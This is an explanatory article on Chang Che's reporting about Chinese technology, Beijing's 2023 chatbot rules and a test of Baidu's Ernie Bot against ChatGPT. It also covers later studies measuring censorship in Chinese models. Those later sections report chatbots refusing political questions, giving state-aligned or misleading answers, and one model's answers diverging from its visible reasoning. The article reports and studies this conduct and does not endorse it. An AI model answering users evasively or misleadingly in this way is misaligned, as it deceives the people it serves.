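# Chang Che's reporting on Chinese AI, chatbots and Beijing's AI rules

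## Who Chang Che is and the early reporting on China's technology industry

Chang Che is a journalist who writes in English about Chinese technology, politics and society. As a technology correspondent for The New York Times, Che covered the months in 2023 when Chinese companies first showed rivals to ChatGPT, the chatbot from the American company OpenAI, and Beijing proposed its first rules for such products. Che's small body of AI reporting consists mainly of an article on the draft rules, a hands-on test of Ernie Bot (the Chinese search company Baidu's chatbot) and, later, a long profile in The Guardian and a podcast. Che had written about the Chinese state and the country's technology companies for about two years before that, and several of the questions in the AI pieces also appear in this earlier work.

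The products at issue are forms of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. During training, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a stretch of text. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make its next prediction slightly better. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and human ratings so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Nobody writes the answers beforehand. The finished model builds each one piece by piece, and the same question can produce different answers.

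That is awkward for a government that wants to control what its citizens read, because China's censorship system relies on companies to check what people write, and a chatbot's text comes from the company's own product. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, makes rules and punishes breaches, but the firms that run the websites and apps do most of the daily work of removing banned material. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires them to stop the spread of such material, delete it and report it. In the early years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, human reviewers at government agencies and technology firms read posts, flagged the sensitive ones and deleted them. AI systems have since taken over much of this work. In one example the think tank gives, a user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague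 a joke about a remark by Xi Jinping on immortality. The message showed on the sender's desktop but disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. A second user tried the same phrase and confirmed that the app had censored it automatically.

### From political theory to the technology beat

Che earned a bachelor's degree in comparative literature from Princeton and a master's in political theory from Oxford, where Che helped found the Oxford Political Review. Editor & Publisher's *Chang Che joins The New York Times Asia Team*, which carries the Times's hiring notice, also reports that Che worked as a consultant on corporate mergers and as a data analyst at Amazon in Tokyo, did research for the New Yorker writer Evan Osnos, and is fluent in Mandarin and Japanese. Che later wrote freelance articles for The Washington Post, The Atlantic and other publications.

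The Atlantic published one of them, *The Nazi Inspiring China's Communists*, in late 2020. It opens with Chinese scholars' defense of the national-security law that Beijing had imposed on Hong Kong that summer, and traces their reasoning to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt held that the sovereign, not the law, must have the final say when values conflict. Chinese universities took up his work in the 2000s, after the philosopher Liu Xiaofeng translated it. Che sees its influence in a 2014 government white paper that put sovereignty over Hong Kong ahead of the city's civil liberties. He concludes that Beijing was moving from breaking liberal norms when convenient to rejecting them on principle.

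The evidence for this comes from the scholars' own publications and from interviews, mostly with academics outside mainland China. Che concedes that nobody knows exactly how much influence these thinkers have on the party's top leaders. The Hedgehog Review (2021) nonetheless singled out the essay as an example of sensational coverage of Schmitt's Chinese readers. That complaint fits the headline, which editors write at most magazines, better than it fits the text. In the text, Che also offers a less dramatic explanation, that Schmitt is convenient for scholars who need a justification for party rule now that class struggle has lost its force. The essay is not about AI, but Che later used much the same method on the draft chatbot rules, reading Chinese texts closely and drawing on outside experts to interpret them.

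Che then joined SupChina, a news site about China later renamed The China Project, where he wrote about business and technology. Biographical notes disagree on whether he was a staff writer or an editor. He arrived during a government crackdown on China's largest technology companies. According to a later summary in The Wire China, a business magazine, regulators blocked the stock-market listing of Jack Ma's financial company, Ant Group, after Ma publicly challenged them. They also investigated the ride-hailing company Didi, which led to $1.2 billion in fines and the reversal of its New York listing, and banned or froze whole lines of business, including online tutoring and mobile gaming. The CAC, which later wrote the chatbot rules, ran the Didi case.

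Che's *What the Didi fiasco reveals about China's fealty to markets* presented the crackdown, which surprised many foreign investors, as a decade in the making. Later research by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) supports a somewhat different chronology, at least for AI. It describes a "Go-Go Era" of heavy investment and minimal regulation from 2017 to early 2020, followed by a "Crackdown Era", and ties such swings to the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. The two accounts are compatible, since a government can accumulate grievances and legal powers for years and use them only when growth seems safe. But the cyclical account also implies that controls will loosen again, unlike an account of steadily tightening control.

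Che also did ordinary company reporting for SupChina. In an article on Convenience Bee, a chain with more than 2,000 unstaffed shops, Che reported the company's claim that it was already profitable and asked whether it could raise enough cash to expand. The site published until 2023, according to its editor-in-chief, Jeremy Goldkorn. Che had left before it covered Ernie Bot that year, and other writers wrote those articles.

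### The remaking of Zhongguancun

Che's fullest treatment of the state's role in technology is *China's Innovation Renovation* (Che, 2022), a cover story for The Wire China published on 22 May 2022. Che tells the history of Zhongguancun, the district of north-west Beijing often called China's Silicon Valley, and asks whether the government can shift the district from consumer apps to manufacturing and science without losing what made it successful.

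The history begins with Chen Chunxian, a plasma physicist who toured Silicon Valley and the Boston technology belt in 1979 and came home to start an evening consulting service. Colleagues accused Chen of betraying science, and an investigation closed the business. Then a sympathetic journalist at Xinhua, the state news agency, described the business to the party leadership as an experiment in spreading technology, and the leadership approved. In 1983 Chen opened what Che calls Beijing's first private enterprise. In 1988 Beijing made the district an experimental high-tech zone, with free rent and tax exemptions for new firms, and in 1999 it raised the district's status to that of the special economic zones. In 2010 Beijing merged more than 16 park operators and city funds into one state-owned company, the Zhongguancun Development Group, which builds and runs the parks and helps startups raise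 money.

Che's sources disagree about how much credit the state deserves. Zhang Jinhui, who manages one of the parks, calls the development "mainly government-led". Sebastian Mallaby, the author of a history of venture capital, says that the government was absent and that investors made it happen. Che divides the credit, saying that American capital and expertise went into individual companies such as Baidu while the state built up the place around them. This seems right as far as it goes, and it explains why the two men differ so sharply, since Zhang is talking about land and buildings and Mallaby about firms.

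Che reported that by 2022 the state wanted a say in what China's technology firms made. The authorities had come to see the big internet companies as a threat to social order, and they worried about game addiction, overwork and the loss of manufacturing jobs. Official language dropped words like "disruption" in favour of "intelligence", "health" and "carbon neutrality". One Chinese economist described the shift as leaving the American road of apps and finance for the German road of high-tech industry. Real estate, finance and the internet had been among the top categories for venture capital in China a decade earlier, but by 2021 the leading ones were semiconductors, biotechnology and IT. Anita Huang of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures told Che that the firm had almost stopped investing in consumer technology.

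The investment figures and Huang's remark are the article's strongest evidence that the policy had changed what people did and not just how they talked. Some of the other evidence is weaker. Cho-Nan Tsai, the software engineer whose failed live-streaming startup opens the story, remembered two hardware startups at his incubator in 2015. By 2022 there were enough to fill a section of the incubator's website. Feng Chong, a maker of virtual-reality and projection equipment, estimated that 5 percent of fellow founders had studied abroad, but the estimate covered only one circle of acquaintances. Zhang and another main source, a researcher at the Zhongguancun Development Group, work for the bodies that run the parks and have good reason to describe the plan as a success.

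Che also quotes sceptics. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, said that the party's system was very good at spreading a technology once it existed, but that money and orders would not so easily produce a cutting-edge chip. That distinction has held up well. Five months later, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and chip supply became a central constraint on Chinese AI. William Kerr of Harvard Business School doubted that any policymaker could design an innovation cluster from nothing.

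Che ends by wondering whether talented Chinese would follow the party into slower, science-driven work. In a 2021 survey by a campus recruitment platform, 63 percent of the graduates asked had said they wanted to become livestreamers. Part of the answer came in January 2025, when the company DeepSeek released a chatbot that matched recent American models at a fraction of the cost. Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told the Columbia Journalism Review that she had previously assumed China's best researchers tended to end up in the United States. DeepSeek's staff seemed to her to be motivated mostly by pride in a research result and a wish to show it to their peers. So at least some talented people did turn to hard technology, though not necessarily because the party directed them to, and Che's closing question leaves little room for that possibility.

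AI hardly comes up in the feature, apart from a driverless-car startup and officials' fondness for "intelligence". Che wrote it half a year before ChatGPT was released.

### A blockchain network with state founders

On 24 July 2022 The Wire China (2022) ran a second cover story by Che, *New Kid on the Block*, about He Yifan, whose Hong Kong startup, Red Date Technology, runs the Blockchain-based Service Network, or BSN. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single computer can change it unnoticed. The technology is best known for cryptocurrencies, which China has banned and which He Yifan calls a "Ponzi scheme". He wanted to use it instead for a set of basic internet services on which other companies could build. He told Che that blockchain would not replace the present internet but would become one of two layers. *China's Blockchain Playbook*, from the Washington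 think tank CSIS, reports his bolder prediction that within decades all information systems will depend on blockchain transmission.

Red Date, a private company, runs the network day to day, but the State Information Center, the payments company UnionPay and the state-run telecoms company China Mobile set it up in 2020, according to DL News. CSIS describes a system that admits only known operators, requires users to register under their real identities and applies the state's content standards. Most blockchain enthusiasts elsewhere want roughly the opposite. The state is more involved in the BSN than in Zhongguancun, where it supplied land and money and, until recently, let founders choose their products. State bodies helped create the BSN, and their rules are part of its design.

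*A Chinese-made Internet?* (2022), the accompanying newsletter from The Wire China, described the West's reaction as the open question now that the network was ready to go abroad. Some American analysts were already alarmed. Yaya Fanusie of the Center for a New American Security had told a congressional commission in 2021 that developers who helped build the BSN were constructing the Communist Party's new internet. But when the international version launched in Hong Kong that September, Forkast found little pushback from the United States. Red Date had placed this version under a foundation in Singapore and said it would be the only Chinese company among the first ten members.

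### Covering China from Seoul

The New York Times hired Che as an Asia technology reporter soon afterwards. According to its notice, Che would leave for Seoul "in September". This must mean September 2022, since The Wire China still described Che as an editor at SupChina when the blockchain story appeared. Che has since left the newspaper. According to a later note in the China Books Review, Che was working on a book about burnout in China. Che has also written about burnout in The Guardian, where *The man making a business out of China's burnout generation* follows Li Jianxiong, a Beijing marketing executive who broke down and went abroad in search of a cure. Che also hosts the podcast *Into Asia* with the writer Ian Buruma.

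By then, Seoul was a normal place from which to cover Chinese technology. In March 2020 China expelled most of the American reporters working there for The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. Later that year, after the Hong Kong security law, the Times moved part of its Hong Kong office to Seoul. Zhou told the Columbia Journalism Review that it is very hard for a foreign outlet's reporter to get a visa, and that Chinese citizens are usually not allowed to work as foreign correspondents in China. Very few journalists can therefore report from inside the country, and most, including Zhou, follow people online and call them.

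Many of those people would rather not answer. Zhou said that a successful American founder goes on television, while a Chinese one avoids attention because it is dangerous. Domestic outlets, most of them state-run, will not make a founder sound critical of the authorities, but a foreign outlet might. It might also turn a remark about a product into a story about rivalry with the United States.

A reporter in Che's position can get official documents, reach academics abroad and try any product open to foreign users, but mostly can't find out what engineers and officials say to one another inside a company or ministry. Founders, investors and park managers were willing to talk for the Zhongguancun feature, perhaps because they had something to promote. Chatbots were a more sensitive subject, and when the CAC published its draft rules for them in April 2023, the text itself was the best evidence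 a correspondent in Seoul could get.

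## What Che reported about Beijing's 2023 rules for chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China published its draft measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. *China Says Chatbots Must Toe the Party Line* (The New York Times, 2023), Che's article on the draft, came out on 24 April, during the comment period. Che described the draft as an extension of China's existing censorship to a new kind of product. ChatGPT was unavailable in the country, but several large Chinese companies had announced rivals. Beijing had set its limits while other governments were still considering theirs.

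### The four requirements

Che reported that the draft required the content of AI systems to reflect "socialist core values", the Communist Party's official list of values, and to avoid anything that undermined state power or national unity. The content also had to be truthful and respect intellectual property, and companies had to register their algorithms with regulators.

All four are in the draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Article 4 begins with the core values and a list of banned content, including subversion, separatism, obscenity, false information and content that "may upset economic order or social order". It also requires generated content to be "true and accurate". Intellectual property appears twice in Article 4 and again in Article 7, which bars infringing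 material from the data used to train a model. Che's list mentions only the duty on what chatbots produce, though Che returns to training data later in the piece. The training-data rule was harder to meet. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions, that developers scrape such data from the web on a massive scale and that its copyright status is murky.

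The registration requirement comes from Article 6, which reused the CAC's existing filing system for recommendation algorithms. The same article required a security assessment before a product's release. Che did not mention the assessment, although testing before release later became the main hurdle for companies. Che also did not mention Article 5, which made a company responsible, as the producer, for everything its product generated, even when another business had built the app around it.

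### Control of information against leadership in AI

Che noted that companies cannot fully predict a chatbot's answers. Even Microsoft was still adjusting its chatbots to remove harmful responses, and a Chinese company had to meet a much higher standard. China's censorship rules are sweeping, keep changing, and cover particular words and dates, such as 4 June 1989, the day of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Che wrote that the draft rules, read literally, required more technical control than Chinese companies had achieved.

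The specialists in DigiChina's collection gave the technical reasons. Kimball Chen noted that training does not give a language model a built-in way to tell what is true. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at CSIS, wrote that censors had long relied on blocking forbidden terms, which would not work on a system that answers each user individually. Companies would instead have to train their models towards acceptable answers, for instance by having people rate responses, and build guardrails around sensitive topics. Triolo called this the "political alignment problem". He also saw a commercial risk, because a heavily guarded chatbot might become too predictable to interest anyone.

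According to Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist whom Che had quoted on Zhongguancun, the political problem was that chatbots hallucinate, or make false or nonsensical statements, while the party wants to manage what people say online. He told Che that generative AI therefore put two of the party's top goals in conflict, "the control of information and leadership in artificial intelligence".

The draft was slightly more forgiving than Che's account suggests. Under Article 15, a company that found a forbidden answer had to filter it, then retrain the model within three months so that it would not recur. This deadline implies that officials expected some forbidden answers. Matt O'Shaughnessy, then also at Carnegie, cited the clause as a sign of flexible enforcement in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), but he too thought that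 literal enforcement would all but prohibit the technology.

Beijing published rules that companies could not meet. Kendra Schaefer, head of tech policy at the Beijing consulting firm Trivium China, told Che that Chinese regulators "move fast and break things". With no opposing party to argue with, she said, they can act on a problem at once and revise the rules later. In DigiChina, Sheehan attributed the speed more specifically to officials' ability to reuse tools from earlier rules, including the algorithm filing system. The CAC's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and similar media, had taken effect only in January and formally covered generated text. But officials had written them with fake audio and video in mind, so they drafted new rules after ChatGPT appeared.

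Che also gave a reason to doubt that censorship will ruin Chinese AI. Western critics had predicted that political control would hold back the Chinese internet, but its companies flourished anyway. The precedent is only partly reassuring, since those companies were mostly deleting what other people wrote. Che reported that experts, none of them named, were divided on whether chatbots could be made to comply. Some doubted that any company could cover the full range of censorship rules, while others thought that enough work could align a model with a set of values, even political ones.

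### ChatYuan

The article uses the example of ChatYuan, one of China's first responses to ChatGPT. The engineer and entrepreneur Xu Liang released it as a mobile app in early February 2023, and he said people downloaded it more than 10,000 times in the first hour. Media reports soon pointed out answers that contradicted the party line. ChatYuan gave a bleak diagnosis of the Chinese economy and called Russia's war in Ukraine a "war of aggression". The authorities shut it down within days.

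Xu told Che that he was working on a more "patriotic" bot. He was filtering out sensitive keywords and hiring more people to review answers and flag problematic ones. He was also training a second model to detect "incorrect viewpoints" so that he could filter them out. The second model addresses the weakness Triolo described. A keyword filter can catch a forbidden name or date, but a gloomy paragraph about the economy may contain no banned words, so catching it requires judging the meaning of the whole answer. According to screenshots, the app was supposed to return on 13 February. It was still offline on 21 April, with a notice that service would resume after "troubleshooting".

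ChatYuan disappeared two months before the draft measures existed, so the authorities did not need new rules to remove a chatbot. Written rules could even help a company in Xu's position, since they would set out what it had to do to stay online. The case is good evidence of the authorities' low tolerance in early 2023, but it involves only one small startup's app, and Xu is the only source for the download figure and the repairs.

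Xu's methods were still in use in July 2026, when Xinhua, the state news agency, reported on the first phase of the CAC's campaign against AI misuse. It said Alibaba was improving its keyword blocking and the startup Zhipu was building a review model for difficult cases, such as a conversation whose intent reverses after several turns.

### Privacy, copyright and the democratic wish list

Experts told Che that the draft was only partly about politics. It also protected personal privacy and the owners of the material companies use to train their models, which is disputed outside China too. Getty Images, for example, had sued the startup Stability AI over the use of 12 million photographs. Che's article calls the company Stable Diffusion, which is the name of its product. Schaefer connected the draft to the new National Data Bureau, through which Beijing was working out who may own, buy and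 sell data.

O'Shaughnessy wrote that many of the draft's provisions were "straight off the wish list" for AI that supports democratic values. The draft prohibited discrimination, made developers liable, banned companies from profiling people based on what they typed, and gave people a way to complain about content that violated their privacy. But he also thought the draft was clearly meant to strengthen authoritarian government. Its vague wording gave officials great leverage over companies, and it did not cover the government's own use of AI. He concluded that principles such as fairness and transparency have little effect without independent institutions to apply them.

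O'Shaughnessy and Che describe the same draft and differ mainly in emphasis. Che covered privacy and copyright in a few paragraphs near the end, and the headline didn't mention them. O'Shaughnessy describes the draft more fully, but Che's order of priorities better matches what happened later, because the revision dropped several of the protections for users.

### From the draft to the Interim Measures

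Che reported that analysts expected the rules to change after consultation with technology companies, and that regulators might also soften enforcement to avoid stifling the industry. The rules did change in less than three months. The CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The comparison below uses Huang and colleagues' translation of the draft and, for the final text, the translation in *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

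| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China only |
| Core values | Output must reflect them and must not upset economic or social order | Providers and users must uphold them; the economic-order clause goes, and a ban on harming the nation's image comes in |
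| Truth | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services to the public | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
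| Identity | Users must give their real identity | Providers must sign a service agreement with registered users |
| Users' data | No profiling based on what users type | No ban on profiling, but no collection of unnecessary personal information |
| Addiction and overreliance | Protection for all users | Protection for minors |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
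| Fines under the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though officials can suspend a service |
| Services from abroad | No specific clause | The CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against them |

The changes on truth and training data matter most for Che's argument because they replaced a guarantee that no developer could give with a duty to make an effort. In *How China's New AI Rules Could Affect U.S. Companies* (Henshall, 2023), Sheehan highlighted this softer language, the narrower scope and new passages encouraging AI development. Some of the change in scope may only clarify the draft, whose Chinese wording can also be read as covering research and development only where they lead to a public service. Toner had noticed at the time that the draft's remaining articles applied only to providers.

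Other changes were smaller than they looked. The Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) lists providers' responsibility for the legality of their training data as deleted, but Article 7 of the final text still requires data from lawful sources. The deleted real-name clause was based on the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. The final text also made the rules stricter by requiring companies to report illegal content to the authorities and giving the CAC an explicit power to act against foreign chatbots.

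The revision helped companies more than users. The ban on profiling disappeared and protection against addiction now covered only minors, while the political prohibitions stayed almost intact. This is not surprising, given who took part in the debate. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, and that large technology companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The economy was weak, and the state's economic planning agency signed the final text directly after the CAC. Schaefer was right that Beijing would revise the rules later, but the revision involved much more debate than her remark implied.

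In a later article for Che's newspaper, *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (The New York Times, 2026), Meaghan Tobin and Xinyun Wu wrote that the 2023 draft had required training data to reflect core socialist values. The draft applied that requirement to generated content, as Che had reported.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Interim Measures are still in force. Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that, in practice, a company must register its model and test it before release with thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics. At least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct", and the training data goes through similar screening. These numbers are not in the Interim Measures; technical bodies associated with the CAC worked out the detailed requirements afterwards. The 90 percent pass mark is much looser than the draft's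 demand that all output be true and accurate, and it allows for occasional forbidden answers.

The testing caused delays at first. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Filings with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then rose from 64 services in 2023 to 238 in 2024, by Singer and Sheehan's count. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's announcement of filings for September and October (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 apps and functions that run on models already on file. The announcement omits the number of rejected applications, so the totals cannot show how strict the tests are.

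Singer and Sheehan suggest two reasons for the easing. Officials have become more confident that companies can control what their models produce, and they may also have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen, one person sees it, while a social media post can reach millions. If so, the conflict Sheehan described to Che in 2023 was real but milder than it appeared. By June 2026, Sheehan was writing that China had largely caught up with the United States while under the world's most burdensome AI rules, though he did not credit the rules for it.

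Regulators still police AI products, though approval has become easier. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign whose targets included unregistered models and weak content filters. In the first phase, Xinhua reported, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. The second phase turned to false information, impersonation and harm to minors. By early September it had led to action against 49,000 accounts and the removal of 5.61 million items, according to Xinhua's report on that phase (2026). These are the regulator's own totals, and they do not show how much of the material was political.

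In September 2026 the CAC published ten enforcement cases, which Xinhua (2026) carried as a list of typical violations. In one case, a company in Jiangsu had run two websites that passed users' questions to several large models without a security assessment. The local office cited the Interim Measures, issued a warning and ordered the company to correct the problem and discipline those responsible. Officials took a Sichuan company's chatbot and image generator offline under other rules, because the company had neither labelled its output as AI-generated nor met the assessment requirements. None of the ten cases involves a chatbot's answer to a political question. Testing may now catch most such answers before release, or officials may prefer not to publicise them.

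Beijing has repeated the sequence that Schaefer described. In December 2025 it published draft rules for "humanlike" chatbots to keep people from becoming dependent on them. The New York Times reported that analysts again thought some provisions would be technically difficult to meet, including a requirement to train the chatbots only on government-approved information. One humanlike chatbot was among the services that completed their filings in September and October 2026.

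## What Che found by testing Baidu's Ernie Bot against ChatGPT

Baidu introduced Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023, four weeks before the draft rules appeared. It was the first rival to ChatGPT from a large Chinese company. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, talked over a recorded video in which, according to Semafor, Ernie answered questions about the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, solved a logic puzzle and made a marketing image. Investors had hoped for a live demonstration. Baidu's shares fell 6.4 percent in Hong Kong, a loss of about $3 billion, Time reported.

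The New York Times' *In China, an Answer to ChatGPT Has an Underwhelming Debut* (2023) appeared in print the next day. The library catalogue record names no author, so Che's involvement is plausible but unconfirmed. The article described the debut as a disappointment and said China had a lot of catching up to do. It also raised the possibility that censorship lowers the quality of the data available to Chinese developers, since censors have spent decades removing text from Chinese websites. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, argued in the article that restrictions throughout a system's design would limit its ability, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *China enters AI arms race, flops disastrously* (2023).

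A recorded video is weak evidence for any of this. Li said that Baidu had recorded it to save time. Semafor offered two other explanations: Google's and Microsoft's chatbots had made mistakes in live demonstrations, and Ernie had still been struggling with basic functions earlier in the month. Baidu was not yet letting journalists try the product. Later in March it cancelled a public launch on the morning of the event, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. The Times could judge only the presentation, and Che did not publish a test of the chatbot until July.

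### Nine questions for two chatbots

By then Baidu had released Ernie 3.5 and made a bolder claim. Citing a report sponsored by a leading Chinese research academy, the company said that Ernie was "slightly inferior" overall to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, but better in Chinese. Che and Wang (2023) set out to check this in *What Happens When You Ask a Chinese Chatbot About Taiwan?* Che talked to the chatbots from Seoul, and Olivia Wang, who covers China for the Times, did so from Hong Kong. They gave Ernie and ChatGPT the same questions and requests in Chinese and printed shortened versions of the answers.

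| Question or task | Ernie 3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Was "zero Covid" a success or a failure? | Described the policy at length and gave no verdict | Could not answer; its knowledge ended in September 2021 |
| What happened on 4 June 1989? | Restarted and suggested a different topic | Explained the deadly crackdown at Tiananmen Square |
| Did Russia invade Ukraine? | Said Vladimir Putin had not invaded but had "conducted a military conflict" | Could not answer, for the same reason as on "zero Covid" |
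| How does the United States affect the situation in Taiwan? | Said China's army was ready for battle against outside interference and separatists | Summarised US policy and listed influences such as arms sales and trade |
| Who said "Let them eat cake"? | Louis XV (wrong) | Traced it to Rousseau's writings and mentioned the rumour about Marie Antoinette (right) |
| Who is Twitter's chief executive? | Linda Yaccarino (right) | Jack Dorsey (out of date) |
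| Stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail | Balanced the bottle on a laptop already holding the book and eggs | Gave an almost workable order |
| Write a classical quatrain, with five characters to a line, about The New York Times | Kept to the form | Wrote a couplet with seven characters to a line |
| Hold a rap battle against the other chatbot | Began well, then praised its opponent and called it "Ernie bot" | Stayed in its role |

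Outside politics, GPT-4 did better on three of the five tasks and Ernie on two. Ernie succeeded on the Twitter question because it could use Baidu's search engine. OpenAI had offered a similar connection with Microsoft's Bing but withdrew it on 3 July, eleven days before the article came out, so the result might have been different in June.

The quatrain is better evidence for Baidu's claim about Chinese, because anyone can count the characters in a line. The two reporters also found Ernie's verses in the rap battle excellent, but the bot mixed up which chatbot it was and said it would fight on as a representative of the human race. They gave that round to ChatGPT. Baidu's claims kept growing, and in October Li presented a newer version live and said it was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4", Fortune (2023) reported.

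Che and Wang wrote that the chatbots' answers may differ because developers train their models on different text, or apply filters and other changes before or after training. Neither company had disclosed its sources, so the reporters could not tell which of these explained a given answer. Matt Sheehan told them that all chatbot companies try to avoid answers considered dangerous or offensive where they operate. In China, he said, the government sets the limits and the penalties are much harsher.

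### What one answer per question can show

The article gives one answer to each question and doesn't indicate whether the reporters asked more than once. Ernie's mistake about Louis XV and its trouble with the eggs could each have been a one-off. Nine tasks are far too few to rank two models, and the article doesn't combine them into a score.

The political part is smaller still, with four topics. GPT-4 could not answer on two of them because its knowledge stopped before the invasion of Ukraine and before China abandoned zero Covid. The direct comparison on censorship therefore rests on Tiananmen and Taiwan, and Taiwan is an awkward case because Ernie did answer, in the language of the Chinese military. According to one of the article's subheadings, Ernie "shut down" on taboo topics, but it did so only on Tiananmen. On the other three topics it avoided a verdict, used a euphemism or repeated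 the official position.

A single answer can still prove that a behaviour exists, and the restart is the most informative result in the article. Missing training data would not cause a restart, because a language model by itself only produces text and cannot reload the page. Some other part of Baidu's product must have caught the question and ended the conversation.

Other testers saw the same behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Between censorship and innovation*, Reuters got requests to change the subject more than a dozen times in March. After Baidu opened Ernie to the public at the end of August, the BBC's *Elusive Ernie* described "Let's talk about something else" as a frequent reply. Feng's *ChatGPT vs Ernie Bot* had also found that Ernie avoided some political questions but did better than ChatGPT on recent facts. These reports confirm the pattern, but Che's test was too small to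 show how common it was.

### How often Chinese models refuse

Two political scientists, Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton, have since measured such censorship in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They aimed to ask each model every question in 100 separate conversations, but could not reach that number for Ernie at every setting.

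They counted two main kinds of failure. A refusal is an apology, a statement that the model cannot answer, or no reply. A "completely inaccurate" answer lacks the essential facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to identify her as a journalist who was arrested. The figures below are rounded, cover questions in Chinese, and come from the study's main text and supplement.

| Model | Developed in | Refusals | Completely inaccurate |
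|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | United States | 2% | 10–11% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 0% | 6–7% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 2 (two versions) | United States | 1–3% | Not measured |

Ernie refused about a third of the questions, while GPT-4 refused about one in fifty. The difference in errors is less clear. Only Ernie and DeepSeek were significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5, and Baichuan had fewer chances to be wrong because it refused three questions in five. The researchers' method for judging accuracy matched human judgments 83 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for refusals. It is also hard to tell what caused an error. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese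 scientist known for work on nuclear weapons, which could be due to censorship or a shortage of text about Liu.

The study also helps explain why Ernie reacted so differently to Tiananmen and Taiwan. The Chinese models refused most often to discuss democratic movements, including Tiananmen, followed by ethnic issues. They refused less often on sovereignty questions such as Taiwan, and seldom on Chinese leaders and policies. Beijing wants people to hear its position on Taiwan but would prefer that they not discuss Tiananmen at all.

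The newspaper test came closer in one respect to what ordinary users see. Pan and Xu sent their questions through programming interfaces and counted individual responses. In separate manual tests, they saw Ernie suggest a new topic and erase the conversation, much as it had for Che and Wang, but their refusal rates don't include such cases.

Refusal rates also don't count answers that sound complete but follow the party line. Researchers at the University of Southern California put more than 600 sensitive questions to DeepSeek's R1 model, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Fewer than 2 percent produced a hard stop with no answer. Over 11 percent of the answers did not match the question or the model's visible reasoning. The 2 percent is not directly comparable to the 36 percent in the table, because the two studies asked different questions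 and the larger figure counts apologies as refusals.

Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom group, found a similar mixture in 2025 when it tried more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics with DeepSeek, Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek refused most often, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer and sometimes misleading answers. Ernie dismissed investigations into the camps in Xinjiang as "rumours" spread by hostile forces. All three refused to discuss Liu Xiaobo. The group campaigns against Chinese censorship and gave no refusal rates, so its test is best read as a collection of examples, like Che and Wang's. It suggests that Ernie's answers on sensitive subjects had become longer since 2023 but no more candid.

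### Training text or deliberate intervention

Che and Wang left open whether training text or later changes explained Ernie's answers, which is hard to determine from outside a company. Pan and Xu tried two comparisons. First, they asked the questions in English as well as Chinese. If the refusals came only from gaps in China's censored internet, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese, because English text about Tiananmen is plentiful. Every model they compared refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The researchers questioned Ernie only in Chinese, so it was not part of this comparison. Reporters Without Borders tested Ernie in other languages and got almost identical answers in English, French and Japanese.

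The researchers then looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Mao Zedong, the charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these far less often, though they should have done badly here too if weak technology or different customers explained the refusals. A version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect had the lowest refusal rate of the four. This fits the idea that the rules mattered, but ChatGLM also came from a university and may have been more open for that reason.

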